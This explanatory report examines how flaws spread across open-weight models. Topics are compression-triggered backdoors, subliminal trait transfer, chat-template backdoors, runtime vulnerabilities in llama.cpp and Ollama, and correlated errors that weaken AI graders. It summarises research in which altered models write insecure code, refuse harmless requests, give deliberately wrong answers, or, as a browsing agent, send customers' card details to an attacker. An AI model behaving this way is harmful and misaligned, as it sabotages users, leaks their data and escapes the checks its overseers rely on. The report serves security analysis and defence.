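Researchers planted all these backdoors themselves and designed several to last. The results show that a backdoor can survive in derivatives, but they don't measure how many public models contain one.

### Behaviour that appears only after compression

Compression rounds a model's parameters, so different originals can produce the same compressed copy. In the earlier Q4_K example, any parameter between −0.40 and −0.30 became −0.35. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can use this to make a model that behaves well at full precision but badly once compressed.

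In one experiment, they measured how often models wrote code without security flaws:

| Model | Original | Altered, full precision | Altered, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 1B | 64.1% | 79.8% | 23.5% |
| StarCoder 3B | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8% |
| StarCoder 7B | 78.1% | 77.1% | 12.7% |
| Phi-2 | 78.2% | 98.0% | 18.5% |

At full precision, three of the four altered models wrote safer code than the originals, and this could attract users. Compression changed their scores on general programming and knowledge tests by only a few points, so the usual checks of compressed models would probably miss the problem. The security test covered just four kinds of flaw in Python code, and none of these models is recent.

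This first attack didn't apply to the K formats, such as Q4_K_M, that most home users have. Because llama.cpp searches for each block's scale, it is impractical to calculate exactly which original weights lead to the same compressed copy. *Mind the Gap*, by several of the same researchers, found that an estimate was good enough. Its attack worked on three models and nine K settings, including Q4_K_M, and one altered model could target all nine settings at once.

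*Mind the Gap* reports that the full-precision and compressed models differed by 88.7 percentage points in how often they wrote insecure code, by 85.0 points in how often they inserted content of the attacker's choice into answers, and by 30.1 points in how often they refused harmless requests.

Third parties make nearly all GGUF files, so an honest uploader could compress an altered model and unknowingly distribute the bad behaviour. The attacker would still have to persuade people to adopt the altered model. Fine-tuning it before compression might also disrupt the attack by changing the parameter values the attacker set. The danger is therefore probably greatest for copies compressed without fine-tuning, which are also what most home users run.

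### Traits passed through unrelated data

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data that has no apparent connection to it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

1. Researchers instruct the teacher to love cats, for example, and have it continue lists of random numbers.
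2. They discard every answer that contains anything except properly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune the student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal and count how often it says "cat".

In the original experiments, the trait passed between models with the same base but not, for example, from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) have since shown in *Beyond Owls* that more than simple preferences can pass this way. They trained a teacher, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students with the same base, trained only on the teacher's number lists, gave French answers to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and 0.0% of those with men's names.

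The students in that test learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which contain more information than the numbers alone. A student trained on only the numbers needed 4.5 million lists, and its rate of French answers peaked at 17.0%.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested whether a skill could pass from one model family to another. They trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, then trained student models on its answers to unrelated questions. A student with the same base model as the teacher improved from 27.3% to 44.1% accuracy, and to 59.8% with a different adapter setting. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family scored 9.5%, about the same as without the teacher's data. Nemotron reached 80.9% when trained on letter counting directly, so it could learn the task.

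### Why a shared starting point helps

A toy model with two parameters, *a* and *b*, can show how a trait might pass from a teacher model to a student through numbers. The model's preference for cats grows with *a*, and the number it produces is 2*a* + *b*. Teacher and student both start with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, so both produce 3. Training the teacher to prefer cats raises its *a* to 1.1, so it now produces 3.2.

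The student is then trained to copy the teacher's number, which is 0.2 higher than its own. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the error. With a step size of 0.1, the student's *a* rises by 0.1 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.04 and its *b* by 0.02. These changes increase the student's preference for cats, although its training data contained only a number.

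A student with a different starting point might use its parameters differently. If its number were *b* − 2*a*, raising the number would lower *a*, and the preference for cats would shrink.

The same argument works for a large network. Let δ be the small change that training made to the teacher's parameters, and let J be a matrix showing how much each output on the unrelated data changes with each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. One training step of size η changes the student's parameters by

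η JᵀJδ

Multiplying this by the teacher's change shows how far the two point in the same direction:

δ · (η JᵀJδ) = η |Jδ|²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's first step never goes against the teacher's change. It goes partly in the same direction whenever that change affects the outputs at all. If the student started from different weights, its J would be different and the two models' outputs would already differ for reasons unrelated to the trait, so the result would no longer hold.

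The proof has limits because real training takes many steps. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that later steps need not keep following the teacher once it has moved far from the shared start. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested longer training on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The student was trained only to copy the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

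The student still recognised 55.3% of real digits, where guessing would give about 10%. On average, 78% of its training steps pointed slightly in the direction that improved digit recognition. When Kitkana and Arora removed that part of each step, accuracy fell to 10.1%, but the student copied the extra outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence for the explanation in a small network. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found in the same kind of test that the student learned the task only if it started with the same parameters as the teacher.

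### How much depends on the shared base

In language models, a shared base helps a great deal but isn't strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied the starting parameters, training data and design of small models separately. They counted a student as a success if its preference for the target animal was stronger than that of every comparable student trained on neutral numbers:

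| Teacher and student | Successful students | Median increase among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting parameters, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting parameters and data | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

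Transfer also occurred between unrelated models, but it was usually much weaker. Most of the Pythia models had only 160 million parameters. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities, sharing the teacher's base model gave no consistent advantage. Preferences passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, including Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. But these probabilities cover animal names even when none appears in the text. Transfer fell sharply when Tang and colleagues excluded those names, which means much of this information was related to the trait.

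Ordinary text can also carry a hidden trait across families. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) hid a sentiment in text generated by a Gemma model and trained both Gemma and OLMo students on it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that selects examples from existing preference data and reports that the method's hidden effects pass to different student models.

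Other evidence suggests that subliminal learning is fragile even when the models share a base. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the adapter's size, disappeared when they fine-tuned all the parameters, and didn't occur in Llama 3.1. The system prompt (standing instructions to the model) also mattered. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without it.

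Transfer doesn't require adapters, however. Tang and colleagues got it by fully fine-tuning a small Pythia model, and *Subliminal Steering* (2026) did so with a method that gives the teacher a stronger bias. A company that trains its Qwen derivative on text from another derivative of the same Qwen model might therefore give it a trait that no content filter would catch. It is unknown how often this happens in commercial training, where the data is larger and more varied.

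### What a repair requires

Since nobody can recall downloaded weights, releasing a corrected base model doesn't fix existing copies or derivatives. The developer of each derivative has to repeat the fine-tuning on the new base using the original data and settings, then test the result and compress it again. Users then have to download the new file and check that their prompts still work.

If a base model has 100 derivatives, each available in ten compressed versions, fully repairing an inherited weakness means 100 new rounds of fine-tuning and 1,000 new compressed files. Some derivatives will have no active maintainer, and others will be missed because they aren't tagged with their base model. Companies' private derivatives don't appear in any public list.

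Repairing a few popular derivatives would help most people who download a new copy, because a small share of models accounts for nearly all downloads. Ollama's maintainers could also point a short model name to the corrected file, although computers that already had the old file would keep it until someone updated them.

The kind of flaw determines what has to be replaced. If harmful behaviour appears only after compression, making new GGUF files from the same weights could reproduce it, so the full-precision model needs repair too. Uploaders should test the compressed file, because the full-precision model can pass tests that the compressed one fails. If a trait came through training data, the derivative's maker has to return to a clean base and use different data, because filtering suspicious words out of the old data and retraining could bring the trait back.

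A backdoor is harder to repair because the maker of a derivative may not know its trigger. Some backdoors survived further fine-tuning on clean data, the obvious remedy. A test that no longer finds the behaviour may have missed the trigger, so starting again from a trusted base is safer.

Jailbreaks are also hard to fix after release. Tan and colleagues tried six existing defences on derivatives of four base models. The new search worked on 67–89% of requests without a defence, and still worked on 47–67% with the best existing defence for each base. Their own defence lowered the success rate to 18–31%. It secretly rearranges and rescales the base model's parameters before fine-tuning, without changing its answers.

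That result is promising but surprising. A jailbreak that works on the original base must also work on a rearranged copy that gives identical answers, so the protection can arise only during fine-tuning. Other teams should confirm the result before companies rely on it. The defence also requires a company to keep its derivative's weights private and to rebuild any derivative it has already made.

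## Flaws in the shared software and files that run the models

A flaw in a model's weights can pass to its derivatives but usually stays within one model family, while a flaw in the software that runs the models can affect many families. Ollama, for example, runs Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with much of the same code, so one flaw there can affect all three. Researchers have documented many such software flaws, but most known abuse of exposed servers didn't require any.

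### Weights, files and runtimes

A GGUF file contains more than weights. It also holds settings, the tokeniser's vocabulary (the list of text units the model knows) and usually a chat template. The template is a short program that arranges each conversation in the layout the model learned in training. The runtime reads all this and does the calculations. A flaw can therefore be in one of three layers:

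| Layer | Who shares a flaw | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | users of the model and of derivatives that inherit the flaw | the model's developer, then the maker of each derivative |
| File | users of that file and of copies made from it | the uploader, then everyone who has downloaded it |
| Runtime | everyone running an affected version, whatever their model | the runtime's maintainers, then everyone who has installed it |

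Runtimes, the programs that run or serve models, can be far more concentrated than model families. In the 2025 scan by Hou and colleagues, Ollama made up 90% of the 172,476 exposed installations. The effective number of runtimes was therefore 1.2, compared with two to five families in most of the counts above. Ollama's share of all use is probably lower, because companies that use vLLM seem to leave fewer servers open. But Ollama and LM Studio both build on llama.cpp, so a flaw in llama.cpp can affect users of both.

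Installing a second model family doesn't protect a host against these faults. The hosts that SentinelLABS found with both Llama and Qwen2 used Ollama to run both.

### Faults in reading model files

A GGUF file includes counts and lengths that specify how much data the runtime should expect. Archibald, in *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities*, describes six flaws in GGML, the library that llama.cpp uses to read these files. The library used the counts and lengths without checking them. If a count was large enough, the calculation of the memory needed could pass the largest number the computer could store and start again from zero. The program then reserved too little memory and wrote past the end of it, which could let whoever made the file run code on the user's computer.

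The flaws affected several programs that load GGUF files, including llama.cpp and the Python library ctransformers. The data company Databricks reported them on 23 January 2024, and the maintainers had added fixes by 29 January. Cisco Talos' *TALOS-2024-1912* describes a similar memory error in the same file-reading code and rates its severity 8.8 out of 10. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2024-21825* (2024) lists versions of llama.cpp from before 9 January 2024 as affected.

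Another flaw was in how llama-cpp-python, a package that lets Python programs use llama.cpp, handled chat templates. It ran the template in a model file without restrictions, so a malicious template could run any command on the computer of someone who loaded the model and chatted with it. OSV's *GHSA-56xg-wfcc-g829* (2024), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates the severity at 9.6 and lists 42 affected releases, from version 0.2.30 to 0.2.71.

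Version 0.2.72 fixed the flaw quickly. The flaw's identification number was reserved on 2 May 2024, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-34359* (2024), and OSV's entry of 13 May already listed the fixed version. The attack would arrive in a model file, but the fault was in the runtime, so one update protected users against every file that tried to exploit it.

### Hidden instructions in chat templates

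A chat template can also do harm without running any forbidden commands, and updating the runtime doesn't prevent this. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added a few lines to existing templates without changing the models' weights. When a user's message contained a chosen phrase, the altered template gave the model hidden instructions, such as telling it to include plausible errors in its answers.

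The tests covered 18 models from seven families. Without the phrase, the models answered about 90% of factual questions correctly, whichever template they used. With the phrase and the altered template, accuracy fell to 15% on average. It fell in every family, to between 4% for GPT-OSS and 25% for Qwen. The attack worked about equally well on llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, because all four run the template before the model receives the message.

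In another test, the researchers ran a web-browsing agent on an altered Qwen3 model and asked the agent to buy two items from a mock shop. In all four trials with the trigger, it sent the customer's card details to the attacker's server and then completed the purchase normally.

An altered template reaches only the people who use that file or a copy of it. In April 2026, Hugging Face had more than 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 distinct templates, so a mistake in a popular template could spread widely as uploaders reuse the template. A malicious change creates a new template, and the attacker has to get people to download a file that contains it. Taking over one of the accounts that supply many of the compressed copies would let an attacker reach many more people.

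Hugging Face's security scans raised no warning about the altered files that Fogel and colleagues uploaded. A company can check a file by comparing its template with the one the model's developer published, but this also flags harmless customisations. Fogel and colleagues suggest looking for suspicious combinations of instructions instead. This would have caught their own files, though they expect a more careful attacker could disguise the change. They told Hugging Face and LM Studio about the problem before publication, but neither had committed to a fix.

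Vulnerable files can also stay in circulation after someone has identified them. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 16,977 Hugging Face models flagged as vulnerable and found references to 22% of them in 5,040 code repositories on GitHub, the main site for sharing software. Models fine-tuned from the flagged ones had only 22,963 downloads in total, so the problem seems to have reached few people through derivatives.

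### Serious flaws in Ollama

In 2024, researchers found that Ollama didn't properly check part of the description that comes with a downloaded model. The flaw, CVE-2024-37032 or "Probllama", allowed a malicious source to write files anywhere on the server and then take control of it. According to LeakIX, most people run Ollama in Docker with default settings, which give the program administrator rights inside its container.

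Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) describes the most widely reported flaw of early 2026, which exposed private data through the code that Ollama uses to compress a model. Ollama did not check the size that an uploaded GGUF file declared for its data, so a false size could make it read past the end of the data and into other parts of its memory. An attacker could obtain other users' conversations, passwords for online services, or company code that someone had sent to a model. The flaw has a severity of 9.1 and affects every version before 0.17.1, according to The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026).

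Cyera estimates that about 300,000 exposed servers were at risk, but other scans in 2026 found far fewer, so the real number could be much lower. Such counts can include many decoys. In September 2025, Censys excluded about half of the 21,100 hosts it had detected, mostly because they seemed to offer more than 45 services each, which is typical of a decoy.

Some real servers would also have been safe because the attack needs access to Ollama's function for creating models, which responded on only 8.6% of the servers that Hou and colleagues sampled in 2025. Their test may have missed some servers where the function was accessible, since even a harmless request for the version number worked on only 2.3%.

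Cyera also writes that Ollama accepts connections from any network by default, but OSV's *CVE-2026-7482* contradicts this. The flaw also put companies' internal shared servers at risk from any employee or intruder on the network.

Two more flaws affect the program that updates Ollama on Windows. It doesn't verify that an update comes from Ollama, and it can save the file in the wrong place. Someone who controls the response to an update request could therefore install a program that runs every time the user logs in. This is much harder than attacking an open server. Researchers at the security company Striga reported both flaws on 27 January 2026 and published them after 90 days without a fix. They consider versions 0.12.10 to 0.22.0 vulnerable. On 10 May, NewMaxx found that the 0.23 releases hadn't fixed the flaws (*Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*, 2026).

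### Unsafe code copied between projects

Companies with data-centre hardware often use other runtimes, but these can share flaws too. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes how one unsafe method spread through several of them. Large models often run on several processors or machines, so the parts of the runtime have to exchange messages. Some runtimes packed these messages with pickle, a Python format that can run code when a program opens it, and accepted them over the network without checking who had sent them. Anyone who could reach the connection might have been able to take over the server.

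Oligo Security noticed the problem in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, then found nearly identical code in other projects. The affected file in SGLang begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's Max Server includes code borrowed from both.

| Project | Response |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | replaced pickle with a safe format in October 2024 |
| vLLM | made a safe new engine the default in May 2025 |
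| Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM | added a check on each message's origin in May 2025 |
| Modular's Max Server | replaced pickle in June 2025 |
| SGLang | only partly fixed when Oligo Security published its findings |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research project | not fixed when Oligo Security published its findings |

Copied code spreads a flaw as effectively as a shared program does, but each project has to find and fix its own copy. Eight months passed between the first and last of the four full repairs. Oligo Security also found thousands of exposed connections that use ZeroMQ, the messaging software involved. It writes that some clearly belonged to working AI servers, but other kinds of programs also use ZeroMQ, so the total isn't a count of vulnerable AI servers.

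Programmers can also make the same mistake independently. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, collected 251 public flaws in 18 AI software projects and grouped those described in enough detail by how they worked. Unsafe loading of model files, for example, accounted for nine flaws in five projects. They then built an AI system that takes a known flaw and looks for the same weakness elsewhere. It found more than 20 new flaws, and maintainers have acknowledged 11 of them. One of the new flaws, in the training program ms-swift, resembled a known flaw in LLaMA-Factory, a similar program with quite different code.

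*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) reports something similar for ordinary bugs. The symptoms and causes of bugs followed similar patterns in five runtimes, including llama.cpp and vLLM, with correlations above 0.5. A single attack wouldn't necessarily work on all five, but a company that uses two runtimes as a safeguard should expect them to share some weaknesses. Attackers can search for repeated flaws with the same kind of AI tool.

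### Could a flaw in Q4_K_M hit half the hosts?

SentinelLABS found the Q4_K_M quantisation format on 48% of hosts and is concerned that a flaw in how quantised models handle tokens could affect many hosts at once. It doesn't cite an actual case.

The warning combines two things that happen separately. Q4_K_M is a way of storing numbers, and it doesn't determine how text becomes tokens. The tokeniser has already converted the prompt before the runtime decodes any compressed parameters, and the decoding arithmetic is the same whatever the prompt says. How far a flaw would spread depends on where it is:

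| Location of the flaw | Hosts affected | Who could fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Code that decodes Q4_K numbers | hosts using that code, with models from any family | the runtime's maintainers |
| Tokeniser code | hosts with models that use that type of tokeniser, in any format | the runtime's maintainers |
| Tokeniser data in the file | hosts with files containing that data | the model's developer and the uploaders |
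| Weights | hosts with that model or an affected derivative, often in several formats | the model's developer and the makers of derivatives |
| Rounding of one model's weights | hosts with certain compressed copies of that model | the model's developer or whoever compresses it |

Only a fault in the decoding code could affect nearly all the hosts with Q4_K_M models, and even then 48% would be a rough estimate of the share of hosts affected. The smaller Q4_K_S format encodes numbers the same way, so hosts using it would add to the total. But llama.cpp has separate decoding code for different processors, so the fault might exist on Nvidia graphics cards and not on Apple computers.

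A flaw in a model's weights would affect only the hosts that run that model or its derivatives, which are far fewer than the hosts that use the file format. The same is true of planted behaviour that appears only after compression.

Bleeding Llama is one of the closest real cases, because the fault was in Ollama's compression code. VPN Central's *Hackers Can Abuse Ollama Model Uploads to Leak Sensitive Server Memory* describes another flaw in that code, CVE-2026-5757, that works in much the same way. Both arise when Ollama processes a malicious new file, so a server could be vulnerable even if all its existing models were uncompressed. The share of hosts running a vulnerable version of Ollama is therefore a better measure of exposure than the share with Q4_K_M. The vulnerable share could be higher or lower than 48%. SentinelLABS is right that uniform systems can fail together, but these cases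 suggest that the shared runtime is a bigger concern than the shared format.

Most recorded flaws in AI software are also of types common in other software. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) studied 295 security advisories on GitHub and found no type of programming error specific to language models. The largest group was injection flaws, in which a program treats someone's input as a command. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) reviewed 2,888 reports about open-source AI components and classified only 116, or 4%, as specific to language models or the software around them. An ordinary mistake in reading files or checking permissions is much more likely than a flaw in token handling.

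### How people have abused exposed hosts

Rapid7 found signs of unauthorised use on more than half of the exposed Ollama servers in its November 2026 scan. The heavy traffic to decoy servers is weaker evidence of abuse, because both researchers and attackers collect model lists.

Intruders don't need a software flaw to do much of this. Ollama requires no password, so anyone who can reach an open server can use its processor at the owner's expense. They may also be able to copy a private fine-tuned model that took months to make. SentinelLABS says home internet addresses are attractive to intruders because other websites tend to trust them. It also found at least 201 hosts with the same kind of "uncensored" instructions, which tell a model to ignore its safety rules, though the owners may have added these themselves.

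There is less evidence that attackers have exploited the flaws in the software. *Ollama "Bleeding Llama" CVE-2026-7482*, a digest written soon after the disclosure, reports no confirmed attacks, although Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)* notes that working demonstration code was already public. Exploit Intel's entry lists no exploitation of the 2024 memory error that Cisco Talos found. According to OpenCVE, the llama-cpp-python flaw isn't in the US government's catalogue of known exploited flaws. Such records are incomplete, especially for servers that keep no logs. Ollama doesn't log requests by default, according to LeakIX, so an owner might never discover a theft.

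None of these reports describes a real attack that depended on a weakness shared by a whole model family. The documented abuse involves open ports, and the main other known risk is unpatched software. Jailbreaks and planted behaviour have transferred between related models in experiments, but attackers have easier ways to misuse an open server. A server's owner can stop nearly all the observed abuse by closing the port or requiring a password, whichever model the server runs.

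### How quickly a patch reaches users

A shared runtime also makes repair easier, because one update can protect people who use thousands of different models. A flaw in the weights might need a separate repair for every derivative. GGML's maintainers fixed their file reader in six days. Indusface reports that Cyera told Ollama about Bleeding Llama on 2 February 2026, and the fixed version came out 23 days later. The Windows updater flaws remained unfixed for more than 100 days.

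After developers publish a fix, every owner still has to install it. According to NewMaxx, Ollama's release notes for version 0.17.1 didn't mention that it fixed a security flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), the official record of the flaw, appeared on 4 May, 68 days after the fix. Not disclosing a flaw gives attackers less help at first, but it also gives owners no reason to install the fix quickly.

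Figures from exposed servers suggest updates spread slowly. In a sample of 4,400 servers, Malware Patrol's *Over 14,000 Ollama Instances Exposed to the Internet* found only about 7% on the latest stable version, while nearly 38% ran one of four old releases from the 0.5 series. LeakIX found in February 2026 that roughly 1,000 of 12,269 servers, or 8%, still ran a version vulnerable to the 2024 Probllama flaw.

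LeakIX's figure allows a rough estimate of how fast vulnerable versions disappear. Suppose every server was vulnerable when the flaw became known sometime in 2024, and the vulnerable share then halved at regular intervals. Reaching 8% by February 2026 takes about 3.6 halvings, or one every four to seven months. At that rate, about 65% to 80% of exposed servers would still have been vulnerable to Bleeding Llama when its official record appeared. Existing owners probably update more slowly, because new servers that started with a safe version also lowered the vulnerable share. Owners who don't expose their servers may behave differently.

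Automatic updates would help, but the Windows updater itself was unsafe. The recommended temporary protection was to turn off automatic updates, which also delays fixes for other flaws.

Ollama's maintainers could reduce the danger of future flaws by adding password protection. Users have asked for it since October 2023, LeakIX reports, and in September 2024 the maintainers rejected a volunteer's working version. They prefer to leave access control to separate software in front of Ollama. The database program Redis had a similar problem, and since 2016 it has blocked outside connections by default unless its owner explicitly allows them. A safer default in Ollama would protect people who never read security advice, but only once they install a version that has it.

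## Whether related models fail together, and what diversity buys

Spreading deployment over several model families makes a single very large failure less likely, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the average damage. It also protects users less than you might expect from the number of families, because the families can share software and models from different developers make many of the same mistakes.

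### The monoculture argument in computer security

In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that the dominance of Microsoft's products was a security risk. In *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, Geer thinks the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest probably introduced the farming term "monoculture" to computing earlier, in 1997.

The blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) gives two reasons why common software suffers more attacks. It is an attractive target, and a virus that spreads to another computer is likely to find the same software there. The second reason applies less directly to model weights, which don't spread between computers by themselves.

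Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, later pointed out flaws in the argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he wrote that one operating system secured by experts is far safer than two set up by less expert staff. He added that two systems provide very little diversity, whereas South American potatoes resist disease because there are hundreds of varieties.

The computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider examined the question when the US Air Force decided to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. Their workshop report, which Schneider (2008) submitted as *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, distinguishes three kinds of attack. The last column applies them to open-weight models:

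| What the attack exploits | Effect of using identical systems | Example with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake in the setup | Helps, because experts can prepare one safe setup for everyone | An Ollama server open to the internet without a password |
| A mistake in the software | Hurts, because one attack works everywhere | A flaw in a runtime or in a family's weights |
| Trust between computers | Can help, because a varied group gives the attacker more weak points to choose from | An agent that obeys messages from another agent with a weaker model |

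Most of the documented abuse of exposed model servers falls in the first row, so a safer default setup would prevent more of it than a wider choice of models would.

*The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) recommends combining identical systems with automated diversity. For example, an operating system can randomise where each program keeps its data in memory. The program still does the same work, but an attack that relies on a particular memory location usually fails. The defence by Tan and colleagues applies a similar idea to weights by secretly rearranging a base model's parameters before fine-tuning.

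### What ten families would change

Suppose 1,000 hosts run open-weight models, and each family has a 5% chance per year of a flaw that disables every host using it. If the flaws are independent, the expected loss is always 50 hosts a year. The number of families changes how much the loss varies around that average, which the standard deviation measures:

standard deviation = 1,000 × √(0.05 × 0.95 × HHI)

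| Families | Expected loss | Standard deviation | Chance of any failure | Chance of losing at least half the hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50 | 218 | 5% | 5% |
| Two of equal size | 50 | 154 | 9.75% | 9.75% |
| Ten of equal size | 50 | 69 | 40% | 0.006% |
| Shares of 50%, 20%, 10% and twenty of 1% | 50 | 120 | 69% | 5% |

Dividing hosts equally among ten families replaces a rare disaster with frequent small failures. Two families protect much less. They reduce the chance of losing every host from 5% to 0.25%, but nearly double the chance of losing at least half. In the last row, the 22 smaller families don't reduce the chance of losing half the hosts, because the largest family can cause that loss alone.

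Whether this is an improvement depends on how damage grows with the number of failed hosts. If the remaining hosts can take over the work of 100 failed ones but not of 1,000, ten families are much better than one. If each failed host causes the same damage however many others fail, the average damage is the same in every row. The owner of a single host faces a 5% risk in every row, so they have little reason to choose a less popular model for the sake of everyone else.

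### Shared runtimes and popular targets

The families are not independent if they all use the same runtime. Suppose the runtime has a 2% yearly chance of a flaw that disables every host, and each of ten equal families has its own risk of about 3.1%. Each host's total risk is still 5%, but failures in different families now have a correlation (ρ) of 0.39. A standard formula gives the number of independent families, *k* being the actual number, that would produce the same variation:

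effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

For ten families this gives an effective number of 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.39), or about 2.2. The standard deviation is 146 hosts instead of 69. With an unlimited number of families, the effective number still could not exceed 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. The chance of losing all the hosts stays at 2% or slightly more however many families there are, and only a safer runtime, or a second one, would reduce it.

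Attackers' preference for widely used families makes diversity more valuable. Suppose a family's risk is proportional to its share of hosts, so that a family with every host has a 5% risk and one with a tenth has a 0.5% risk. The expected loss is then 50 × HHI, which is 50 hosts with one family, 15 with the unequal shares in the table, and 5 with ten equal families.

Diversity probably helps less than this suggests, because an attacker can work on several families at once and some jailbreaks transfer between unrelated models. Popular models also attract people who look for flaws in order to fix them.

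### Mistakes that models share

Models can also fail together without being attacked. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

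On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer raised a pair's agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. Pairs that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time, about 27 points more than chance, so most of the excess agreement was not due to family. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different developers.

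Some pairs of models were far more alike than their names suggest. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, so using both would have added almost no diversity. Kim and colleagues found no public statement of a connection between the two.

Models can make errors on the same questions without sharing a flaw, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models each answer 90% of easy questions correctly and 10% of hard ones, and a test has equal numbers of both. Each model scores 50%. Even if their errors on each question are independent, they will be both right or both wrong 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), compared with 50% if all the questions were equally hard.

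*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards, adjusting for how hard each question was. The correlations shrank considerably, and some became slightly negative. But the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model fails a question because all of them learned the same falsehood, the method may count the question as hard and miss the shared flaw. For example, OpenAI's models did not appear correlated when the researchers analysed them alone, but the correlation emerged as they added models from other companies.

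The Hugging Face data provides clearer evidence of a family effect because it covers 451 mostly open-weight models from many developers. The models formed two clusters, which matched their origins, such as contributor and family, better than their accuracy or strengths by subject.

Studies that compare pairs within and across families suggest that the effect is real but often small. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine families, and *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images. The last two columns use the formula above to estimate how many independent models a pair is worth:

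| Models and test | Error correlation within families | Error correlation across families | Value of two models from one family | Value of two models from different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 language models, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 | 1.31 | 1.37 |
| 15 language models, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 | 1.43 | 1.45 |
| 17 image-and-text models | 0.67 | 0.53 | 1.20 | 1.31 |

Choosing the second model from another family adds the equivalent of 0.02 to 0.11 of an independent model. These correlations are not adjusted for difficulty, but when both models are wrong, the user gets two wrong answers whatever the reason. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three closed models from different companies, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

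### When models check one another

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. A grader that shares the other model's misconceptions will accept its mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), a large Qwen2.5 model marked 71% of a small Qwen2.5 model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama 3.1 model's. The small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had known answers.

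The study measured similarity by how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy would predict:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

On Goel and colleagues' measure of similarity, independent models score 0, and two models score 1 only if they always choose the same answer with complete certainty. The measure counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives each answer. All nine models used as judges gave higher grades to models more similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy. Among 130 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If that continues, finding an independent grader will become harder as models improve.

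Adding graders doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth only 2.2 independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

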